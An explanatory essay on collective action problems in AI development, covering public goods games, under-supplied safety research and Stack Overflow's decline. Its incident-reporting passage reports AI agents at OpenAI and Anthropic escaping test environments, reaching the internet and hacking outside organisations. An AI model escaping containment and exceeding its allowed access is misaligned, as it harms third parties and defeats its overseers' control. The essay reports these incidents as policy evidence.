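# Collective action problems in AI development, and how regulation, markets and self-organisation address them

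## What a collective action problem is

A collective action problem occurs when individually sensible choices lead to a worse result for the group than one it could have reached. A fishing village that empties its own bay has this problem, and so does an apartment building where everyone wants clean stairs but nobody sweeps them. Economists and political scientists developed most of the theory in the second half of the twentieth century, with trade unions, taxes, pastures and pollution in mind. Researchers later applied it to artificial intelligence because a few companies and states compete to build more capable systems, while everyone would share the damage if one went badly wrong.

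*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, is an early statement of the AI case. Several companies are building similar systems, and the first to market earns the most. If one company spends less on testing to move faster, it improves its own expected position and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut testing too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions they would have held anyway, but all of their systems are more dangerous. The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may not exist. In many markets latecomers do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before they enter.

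A group's failure to cooperate sometimes benefits people outside it. A price war is a collective action problem for the firms in it. Each would earn more if all kept prices high, but each undercuts the others, and customers pay less. The worrying cases are those that also harm outsiders. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person or firm acting an externality. An unsafe AI system can impose large costs of this kind on people who never bought it.

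### Why people with a common interest often fail to act on it

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and agree about the goal. Social scientists had previously taken it for granted that they would. His later entry *collective action* (2008), in a dictionary of economics, gives the example of a tariff. Farmers who grow the same crop all gain if the government taxes imports of it. But a farmer gets the higher price whether or not he has paid dues to the farm lobby, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes. So he and his neighbours all keep their money. Benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to provide it is called free-riding.

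Olson thought the problem gets worse as the group grows, for three reasons that add up. Each member's share of the benefit shrinks, so members have less reason to act for the group. A small subset of members is also less likely to gain enough from the benefit to provide it alone. Finally, organising becomes harder, because there are more people to find, bargain with and hold to an agreement.

Olson accordingly sorted groups into three types. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much from the shared good that it would provide it alone, so the good will probably appear without any organisation. An "intermediate" group has no such member, but is small enough that members notice who contributes. Olson declined to predict what happens there. In a "latent" group, nobody notices when one member fails to contribute, so nobody reacts, and nobody contributes. Frontier developers, the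 companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, are few enough to watch one another closely. That makes them look like an intermediate group, the type for which Olson's theory is least useful. The public that bears the risk looks much more like a latent group, similar to the consumers, taxpayers and unemployed people whom Olson listed as having common interests but hardly any organisation.

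Large groups sometimes organise. Olson explained this by selective incentives, which reward or penalise each member depending on whether they have contributed their share. Unions make membership a condition of the job. American farm organisations deduct dues from farmers' cooperative rebates. Medical and legal associations offer their members insurance, referrals and certification. In each case, members pay for a private benefit, and their payments also fund the common cause.

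Some of Olson's evidence for the advantage of small groups is thin. He cited a study of a bank in which the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. But the bank's secretary had explained that committees should be small when the bank expected action and relatively large when it wanted points of view, so the bank may have chosen the size to suit the task. The sociologist Pamela Oliver and a co-author attacked the general claim in a paper on the paradox of group size. They argued that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute them, and that when a theory conflicts with empirical research, the theory is usually at fault.

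### The commons, and the communities that manage one

While Olson wrote about supplying something, the biologist Garrett Hardin wrote about using something up in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). In his example, a herder who adds one more animal to a shared pasture keeps all the profit from it, while all the herders share the damage from the extra grazing. Each herder therefore has reason to add animals, and when they all do, the pasture fails. Pollution is the same problem in reverse, since a factory owner puts something bad into the river instead of taking something good out of it. Hardin saw two solutions. One was private property, which he thought worked for pastures but encouraged pollution, because the owner of a riverbank thinks he has the right to muddy the water. The other was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning laws and taxes that people accept because the alternative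 is ruin.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied how users of shared resources behave. The field evidence did not fit Olson's argument, which Ostrom recalled had by then become known as the "zero contribution thesis". Her group screened more than 500 case studies and kept those with enough detail to compare, which left 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the fishing groups, 33 had worked out informal rules about who could fish where. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. These cases show that communities can succeed, but the proportions do not indicate how often they do so in general, because the sample included only cases that somebody had found interesting enough to write up.

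Laboratory experiments by the same group help explain when the pessimists are right. Eight players each divided tokens between a safe investment and a common pool whose yield fell as more people drew on it. Standard theory predicted that they would put a total of 64 tokens in the pool, although they could have earned considerably more by stopping at 36. Players who could not communicate did even worse than predicted. When the experimenters let them talk, overuse fell, even though their promises were not binding. Hardin's herders behave like the players who could not communicate, but real herders talk, watch each other and punish cheats. Ostrom drew up a list of design principles based on the practices of the systems that lasted.

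### Four kinds of goods

Both stories depend on two properties of the good at stake. A good is excludable if its supplier can stop people who have not paid from using it. It is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. Together, these properties define four types of good, each shown here with an example from AI.

| | Rivalrous | Not rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an hour of computing time on an AI chip | Toll or club good: the trained weights of a closed model, which the owner can license any number of times |
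| **Not excludable** | Common-pool resource: the time of volunteers who maintain free software | Public good: a published method for testing whether a model is safe |

Ordinary markets handle goods in the top left cell well. Olson's free-riders under-supply the goods in the bottom right cell, and Hardin's herders overuse those in the bottom left. In practice both properties come in degrees, and people can change them. For example, a safety method that a company keeps secret sits in the top right cell, but it moves to the bottom right when the company publishes it. Rivals then benefit for free, which is good for safety but gives the company less reason to pay for the research.

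### The public goods game

Economists study free-riding with a simple game. Each of n players starts with an endowment e and puts some amount c of it into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they paid in. A player who contributes c therefore receives

e − c + (r/n) × (sum of all contributions).

Each unit a player puts into the pot returns r/n to that player and r to the group as a whole. The player therefore loses by contributing if r is less than n, while the group gains if r is more than 1. When r is between 1 and n, each player does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do, yet all of them would be better off if everyone gave everything. Outside that range there is no dilemma, because the project loses money when r is below 1, and the contributor gets back more than they gave when r is above n.

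Now let four developers each have 10 units that they can put into shared safety research, with r = 2. Every unit spent produces two units of value, half a unit for each developer. One developer's payoffs look like this:

| Others who contribute their 10 | Payoff if it contributes 10 | Payoff if it contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 |
| One | 10 | 15 |
| Two | 15 | 20 |
| All three | 20 | 25 |

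If all four developers contribute, each ends with 20, compared with 10 if none do. But in every row, the developer ends with 5 more if it keeps its money, because a contribution of 10 returns only 5 to the contributor and the other 15 goes to its rivals.

Developers can gain from cooperation even if some don't contribute. If three contribute and the fourth free-rides, the three end with 15 units each, more than the 10 they would have if nobody contributed, and the fourth ends with 25. The benefits can also be unequal. If one developer had so much to lose from an accident that it captured 60 percent of the value of safety research, its contribution of 10 units would return 12. It would contribute alone, and the other three would split the remaining 8 without contributing. Olson called this a privileged group, and he called the uneven burden the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

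The formula also helps explain the disagreement about group size. If r stays at 2 and the number of developers rises from four to ten, each contributor gets back 2 units instead of 5 from the 10 it puts in. This is Olson's case, in which a fixed benefit is divided among more people. Research findings can largely be shared without reducing what each developer gains. If every developer gains half a unit from each unit anyone spends, regardless of group size, a contributor in a group of ten still loses 5 units on its own contribution, but full cooperation now gives each developer 50. A larger group then makes cooperation harder because agreement is harder to reach and shirkers are harder to spot, and a group can work on both problems.

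### Four games that look alike from outside

Different incentives could lead two companies to both cut their safety testing, and what would help depends on which incentives they face. In the tables that follow, developers A and B each choose to keep to a safety standard (cooperate) or drop it (defect). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

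**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The public goods game above is this game with more players. A developer that is certain its rival will cooperate still does better by defecting, so goodwill and good information don't help. The players need enforcement, and any fine larger than 1 for defecting would be enough, because it makes cooperation the better choice in both columns.

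Repeating the game can deter defection without a fine. Suppose each player threatens to defect for ever after the other's first defection. If the chance of another round is always above 50%, defecting for one payoff of 4 and then 2 in every later round is worth less than cooperating for 3 in every round. Ostrom's group found no community that punished people this way. Real communities started with small penalties and raised them for repeat offenders. Both kinds of punishment require later rounds, and Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress would make development more like a game that the companies play only once.

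**Assurance game, or stag hunt**

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each player wants to cooperate provided the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and two well-meaning developers can remain in the worse one indefinitely because neither dares to cooperate first. With these payoffs, A should cooperate if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to cooperate. The players need either trust or a way to check on each other. A fine would also work, but it is more than the situation requires.

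**Chicken**

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, as when two drivers head straight at each other and neither swerves. A developer that expects its rival to defect would therefore rather hold back. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one player defects and the other cooperates, and each player prefers the one in which it defects. A signal that settles who gives way, such as a rule of precedence or an agreement to take turns, is enough to avoid mutual defection. Keeping both players at mutual cooperation (3, 3) requires enforcement, because each could get 4 by defecting. The particular danger of chicken is that a player can gain by looking reckless, and both may try it at once.

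**Pure coordination**

| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format X | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format Y | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two companies that want to exchange accident reports need to use the same format, but they don't care which. Somebody only has to announce a format, because neither company then has a reason to use a different one.

Definitions of a collective action problem differ in which of these games they include. The philosopher Jon Elster required that each individual do better by not cooperating regardless of what the others do, which fits only the prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues required only that each do better by not cooperating given what they expect the others to do, which also covers the stag hunt between companies that distrust one another. They also name five conditions that make cooperation more likely, four of which concern the payoffs.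 Cooperation is more likely when mutual cooperation brings large gains, mutual defection brings severe losses, a player who cooperates alone loses little, and a player who cheats gains little. The fifth condition is trust, which concerns what each player believes the other will do.

### How separate efforts add up

So far, the amount of the shared good has been the sum of everyone's contributions. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) describes other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the group gets only the smallest individual contribution, written as X = min xᵢ in Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to the paper. For example, if many landowners each build a section of a sea wall, the wall protects them only as well as its lowest section does. Under a best-shot rule, the group gets the largest contribution, and the rest add nothing.

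AI safety has plausible examples of each. Testing a model for thousands of possible faults is a sum, because the result depends mostly on the total hours spent. Keeping a dangerous model out of criminal hands is a weakest-link good if several companies hold equivalent models, because criminals need to steal only one. A reliable technique for detecting deception by a model would be a best-shot good, since only one team has to find and publish it.

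Suppose the four developers again have 10 units each, but each now receives twice the smallest contribution. If all contribute, each still ends with 20. If one holds back, the payout is zero and it ends with only the 10 it kept, so it loses by free-riding. This is an assurance game, in which the risk of contributing is that another developer won't, which leaves the contributors with nothing. A developer should contribute only if it thinks the chance that all the others will is above one half. If it thinks each of them is 90 percent reliable, independently of the rest, that chance is 73 percent with three others but only 39 percent with nine. Cooperation can therefore fail in large groups here too, even though no one gains by free-riding. The example leaves out rivalry. If a single careless developer also won a market worth more than 10 units, universal care would no longer be an equilibrium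 and the four would need enforcement.

If each developer instead receives twice the largest contribution, a developer that pays alone ends with 20, and the other three, who paid nothing, end with 30 each. This is a game of chicken, because each developer wants someone to pay but would prefer that another developer do it.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free-riding would be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under best-shot. Their subjects behaved that way when they took turns and could see earlier choices. When they chose simultaneously, they still made partial progress. Developers in an AI race are often closer to the second condition, because outsiders can rarely observe what a developer spends on safety.

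The economist Scott Barrett applied the same division to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). The type of problem determines which countries a government has to persuade. Deflecting an asteroid takes one capable country. Slowing climate change depends on the total emissions of all countries. Eradicating smallpox required success in every country that still had it, including the poorest and worst governed, so the rest of the world had good reason to pay for the work there.

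### Bringing the distinctions to AI

De Neufville and Baum (2021) complain that much of the early writing about AI races used little of this. Their paper, *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, is a review from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. They define collective action broadly, as the actions of two or more agents that in some way combine to achieve a result, which includes easy cases as well as hard ones. They mainly distinguish situations in which individual and collective interests converge, such as settling on a common platform, from those in which they diverge, such as a hostile race. They then ask whether the good is excludable or rivalrous, and whether the result depends on one actor or on a combination of many. The institute's summary of the paper, also titled *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a race need not be harmful.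 It might bring useful systems sooner, and it becomes dangerous when the wish to be quick conflicts with the general interest in safety.

De Neufville and Baum divide remedies into three types taken from the older literature: government regulation, private markets and community self-organising. The first two roughly match Hardin's coercion and property, and the third is what Ostrom found in the fishing villages. A government can fine a developer that defects, or tax everyone to pay for research that none would fund alone. A market can work where someone can exclude those who don't pay, or where insurance prices make a careless company bear the cost of its own risks. In self-organising, companies or researchers write their own rules and monitor one another, which requires the least state involvement but the most trust among members.

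The three headings classify proposals but don't show which would work on AI companies. De Neufville and Baum judged that all three could help, that none was likely to address every problem, and that a mix at different scales was more promising than a single solution. De Neufville's short account of the review, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), adds that any such arrangement has to allow for how open developers are about their technology. A regulator can't fine a company for an undetected breach, and companies in a stag hunt won't trust a rival whose testing they can't check.

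## Safety research and other public goods that developers under-supply

When a developer publishes its test methods, results and accidents, outsiders can check its work, but rivals also benefit from work it paid for and critics gain evidence to use against it. Most shared goods in AI development have this problem, and the people who benefit most from them are often not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make a fake nude image of a stranger, the stranger is harmed but has no contract with the developer.

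The table lists five of these goods. The last column uses Hirshleifer's distinction between results that depend on the sum of efforts, on the weakest effort and on the best effort.

| Shared good | Who pays | Who benefits | Can the owner restrict its use? | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Whoever employs the researchers | All developers and the public | Only until publication | The best effort for a new technique, the sum for finding faults |
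| Evaluation methods and benchmarks | Developers, universities, government institutes | Developers, buyers, regulators | Yes, and secrecy sometimes keeps a test useful | The best effort for a method, the sum for coverage |
| Incident and near-miss reports | The company that had the incident | Anyone who might repeat the mistake | Yes, until somebody discloses it | The sum |
| Technical standards | Those who draft them and those who comply | Developers, buyers, regulators | Rarely | The best effort for drafting, often the weakest for compliance |
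| The industry's reputation | Careful developers | All developers, including careless ones | No | Largely the weakest developer |

Safety research is the standard example of a public good that AI developers under-supply. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies already make small improvements to known methods, and that the shortage is likely to be worst in exploratory work. A company that refines a method for its own model gets most of the benefit quickly, but one that spends three years on an idea that may fail bears the whole cost, even though everyone will use the idea if it works.

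Any number of people can use an evaluation method without making it less useful to others. But a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) becomes less reliable once its questions get into a model's training data, because a high score may then show only that the model has memorised the answers. Test-makers therefore often keep their questions secret, which makes the results harder for others to verify.

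A company that publishes an incident report pays to produce it and looks bad as a result. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and tools. Anthropic then reported three incidents in which its own agents had reached the internet and hacked other organisations, according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. OpenAI's disclosure may have led Anthropic to search its records, or made it less damaging for Anthropic to admit its own incidents, but the timing alone doesn't prove either. Near misses are easier to hide because there is no outside victim to complain. Companies can also share reports privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but that makes the reports a club good, and universities and smaller developers learn nothing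 from them.

One competent group can draft a standard, but getting developers to follow it is harder if compliance is expensive. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares shared standards for safety assessment to the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, which needed both producing and consuming countries to take part. It warns that developers may move to places with lighter rules. A common format for accident reports would not drive developers away, because agreeing on one is a pure coordination problem.

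### Why one developer's accident hurts the others

Customers, voters and officials often can't tell a careful developer from a careless one. Askell and colleagues compare AI systems to aviation software, whose safety passengers can't evaluate. Buyers who can't judge a system's risk can't pay more for a safer one, and people treat an accident at any developer as evidence about AI systems in general. This is partly reasonable, because developers train similar models by similar methods. Anthropic's three incidents, for example, suggest that OpenAI's trouble was not unique to OpenAI.

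Suppose an accident would cost each of four developers 25 in lost sales and stricter rules, and one of them could prevent it with testing that costs 40. The group would save 100 by spending 40. But the developer that pays for the testing would save only its own 25, so it doesn't test. If customers could identify and punish only the developer responsible, that developer would face the whole loss of 100 and would pay for the testing. A shared reputation therefore gives developers a weaker incentive than individual reputations would. A shared reputation also resembles Hardin's pasture, because each risky release draws on public trust that all developers need.

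Governments, too, may treat developers as a group. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* attributes the decision to the same worries about cyberattacks that had led to Anthropic's Fable model being blocked earlier that month. Officials might have stopped GPT-5.6 anyway if its abilities were similar to Fable's, so the decision is better evidence that their concern extends across companies than that one company caused another's delay.

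Public opinion also turned against the industry as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* collects polls taken after the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned about the dangers of AI. In one poll, nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. In another, 64 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Neither poll isolates the effect of the attack, and Mowshowitz doubted that the shift would be as large once adjusted for how much attention people were paying to AI.

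An accident at one developer can help its rivals if customers switch to them. It is most likely to harm the rivals too when it exposes a fault in a method they also use, or when it leads to a law that binds every developer.

### How much goes to safety

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. Outsiders have since counted staff, publications and grants, which measure different things.

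Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, estimated that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson commissioned the estimate for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) after the companies declined to give her numbers (figures from Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*).

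The figure could be too high or too low. Glass.ai counted temporary fellows and participants in bug bounty programmes. But a search of public profiles misses people, and Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the true number because all its key teams do safety work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called their figures too low, but none of the three companies offered an alternative.

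For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then fitted a trend for each company. The estimated share of safety research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, though the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did.

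Readers found two serious problems with this. Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate site that Finke had not searched. Developers also rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so safety makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research. A company could therefore raise its score by keeping more of its capability research secret. DeepMind also publishes a good deal of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share but isn't evidence of its priorities.

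Spending is even harder to compare. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. The total is the sum of $4.5 billion in revenue and a projected loss of $5.2 billion, both from press reports near the end of the year. DT Next's *Future-proofing* cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. Anthropic's estimated training spending in 2025 was about forty times that amount. But McAleese used grant databases, which don't show what companies pay their own safety staff, and some of Anthropic's training spending presumably went towards making its models safer.

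Even counting people outside the companies requires guesswork. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* relies on guesses about what fraction of the staff at each non-technical organisation worked on AI safety. A reader objected that the count included Google DeepMind but left out the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and the author agreed to add more companies.

A small share doesn't by itself prove under-supply, because the right share might be small. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to calculate how much would be worth spending to reduce the risk that AI wipes out humanity. He combined guesses about the size of that risk with assumptions about how far money reduces it, and based the value of a saved life partly on what countries spent to reduce deaths from COVID-19. Almost every scenario justified spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year for a decade, which is about $300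 billion a year for the United States. The average across his simulations was 8 percent. The justified amount falls sharply if the risk is low, or if it is high but spending can't reduce it. Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be, so the model gives better support for spending more than $100 million than for any particular figure.

### Why companies supply some of it anyway

In the public goods game with equal players, a purely selfish developer contributes nothing. But real developers publish safety papers, release testing tools and sometimes give away whole models, and they have several private reasons to do so.

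One reason developers invest in safety is that they need the result themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each business over the access fee. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. In the basic version, only the businesses lose money when the model gives bad advice. The supplier still invests because a safer model is worth more to the businesses, so it can charge them more for access.

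But the supplier may invest too little, because it collects only part of the gain. For example, extra training that costs 60 and saves five customers 20 each is worth doing, but if bargaining splits the gain of 100 equally, the supplier receives 50 and loses 10. The businesses, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, since each hopes to take sales from the others. Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors that more training data can reduce, so it doesn't show that suppliers have enough reason to prevent catastrophes.

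Recruitment and reputation also give companies reasons to do safety research. Researchers often want to publish, and Askell and colleagues point out that technology workers care about the effects of what they build. A company may also want safety work to show when the public becomes worried. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) argued that a public "wake-up moment" within one to three years was likely enough for AI companies to plan for it. Reputation is weakened as a motive because a company can win praise for a promise before it spends the money to keep it. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised to use 20 percent of its computing power on safety research, but it dissolved the team within a year.

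The remaining motive is to sell something else. A company that sells one product can gain by making a complementary product free, as a printer maker would gain from free paper. Open-weight models are the clearest test of this motive in AI. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Released weights are a public good, though they can still cause harm. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* warns that Chinese developers' tendency to release weights could spread dangerous capabilities to groups that no state controls.

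Meta released the weights of its Llama models for several years, although training them was expensive. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that free release did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business. Meta sold advertising, and it wanted to avoid depending on a rival's closed system. In April 2026 it replaced Llama as its top model with Muse Spark, whose weights it did not release. This fits the theory's prediction that a company will stop giving a model away once it expects to earn more by keeping it, though it may go on releasing others. But a company that had become more worried about misuse would behave in the same way, and we can't tell from the switch alone which motive mattered more.

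Some AI start-ups publish code before they have anything to sell. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that researchers founded 29 independent AI laboratories over two years and raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product, but slightly more than half had published code, often as research demonstrations. Sales of a complementary product therefore can't explain all of these releases. The laboratories may have wanted to impress recruits and investors, which would also explain why so much of the code was for demonstration.

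### Safety research that also speeds up capability

Critics doubt that safety research is simply a public good that everyone should want more of, because it can also help developers make products they can sell. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

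Research into how a model reaches its answers could help an overseer spot problems, but it could also help an engineer build a more powerful model. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think some safety work is easy to separate from capability research, such as tools that detect harmful content, procedures for responding to incidents, and shutdown mechanisms, while alignment research (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend) and methods for supervising systems that are hard for people to check are harder to separate. Reliability is difficult to classify because a more reliable system is both safer and worth more.

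The dispute affects which safety research counts as under-supplied. Companies have a commercial reason to fund safety work that also improves their products, so public money does more good where no product benefits. Publishing findings is also less clearly helpful, because a rival may use them to speed up its own development. Governments may withhold findings for the same reason, if they fear a competitor's capabilities more than its accidents. Blomquist and colleagues add that treating safety research as a public good could reduce private investment, if companies expect to pay for research and then have to share the results.

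The overlap between safety and capabilities work also makes the spending figures harder to interpret. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has reportedly raised $8 billion and plans to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Counting that $8 billion as safety spending would change the total far more than correcting any error in McAleese's estimate. One commenter on Finke's post argued that the companies' safety teams make the world slightly less safe, because without them it would be easier to persuade governments to shut the companies down. That argument assumes the teams do nothing to reduce the worst risks, which is a stronger claim than that some of their work also advances capabilities.

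### Who fills the gap

The British government is the largest public funder of model testing. Its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before release, received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million (Mint, *AI oversight*). In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), which the Treasury said would help develop standards (LBC, *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*). The same government budget gave £40 million to a new unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). A public investigator can publish lessons that the company involved would prefer not to disclose.

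The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. FedScoop's report on a congressional hearing, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, describes a bill that would double that to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI needed closer to $100 million, but withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know the right figure. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), published on the day of the hearing, reports a pledge for using AI in science that is 500 times CAISI's annual budget.

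Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. British taxpayers were therefore paying to find vulnerabilities in American products used all over the world. CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the companies did not list. It still tests models, but in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, so outsiders have less chance of learning what it finds and the results no longer serve as a public good.

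Governments can also pay for computing time. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, to give academics access to it. An hour on a chip is a private good, so such a programme produces a public good only if its users publish what they learn. Companies also contribute in kind. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Credits cost the companies less than their list price and get the lab's scientists used to the companies' products.

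A shortage of skilled people may limit safety research outside AI companies more than a shortage of money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the CAISI hearing that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. Hashim's newsletter reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science. It also lists Jones, whose model justified spending far more on safety, among the economists who had recently left universities for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind.

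## Web content and volunteer software work as shared resources

AI developers also depend on resources that outsiders maintain, often without pay. They train models on websites that volunteers wrote, and they build products with free software. Both resources can suffer once people start using the models.

Web text is a public good. Copying it doesn't use it up, so any number of developers can train on the same Wikipedia article, but it goes out of date unless people keep adding to it. Attention, server capacity and reviewers' time are common-pool resources, like Hardin's pasture. Someone who gets the answer from a chatbot may never visit the site, a server can handle only so many requests at once, and a volunteer who spends an hour on a false bug report can't spend it on a real bug.

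### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Researchers have studied this most closely on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. AI developers trained their models on its archive. Those models can now answer a programmer's question in seconds, so it is sensible to ask them. But the exchange stays in a private chat, so the next person with the same problem can't find it. Volunteers also have less reason to visit the site.

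*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were its Russian version and a Chinese counterpart, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two covered mathematics, at which ChatGPT was then poor. Six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to the other sites. ChatGPT probably drew some questions away from those sites too, which would make the true effect larger.

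Stack Overflow was already shrinking, though, before ChatGPT sped up the decline. Weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, then to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014. Many users blame hostile moderators, according to Briefly's *Stack Overflow in freefall*, and an archive with millions of answers also leaves fewer new questions to ask.

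Stack Overflow now receives few new questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* reports 17,938 questions for December 2024, 3,314 for December 2025 and 1,442 for July 2026, which is 99.3 percent below the March 2014 peak. Users asked more questions in July than in June, but a one-month rise does not establish a recovery. A six-month comparison cannot show how much of the later fall was due to AI. Repeating the comparison today would also be hard, because Chinese programmers have capable chatbots of their own.

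The loss would matter little if people had only stopped asking questions that the archive already answered. Sharma and Li's study of 9.3 million questions, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, partly supports that explanation. After ChatGPT's release, posts on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent, while posts that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent, though the data end in 2023. But Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts received about the same votes as before and that experts reduced their posting about as much as beginners did, which suggests that good questions disappeared too.

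Later data show a similar pattern. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to grade the difficulty of a sample of questions about the programming language Python. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent, while the share of basic ones fell from about a third to 7 percent. But the total number of questions was also falling. If these shares held for the whole site, Stack Overflow received about 1,800 advanced questions in December 2025, down more than four fifths from roughly 11,000 a month around the time of the release.

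Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped users by what they had posted in the year before ChatGPT's release. Users who had mainly answered questions, about 2 percent of the total, had written most of the answers, and they posted fewer after the release. Users who had mainly asked questions posted more answers. Their answers increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, but askers accepted a smaller share of them. Kim and colleagues also cite a study of Wikipedia, which found that page views and edits fell more for articles that overlapped heavily with ChatGPT's answers.

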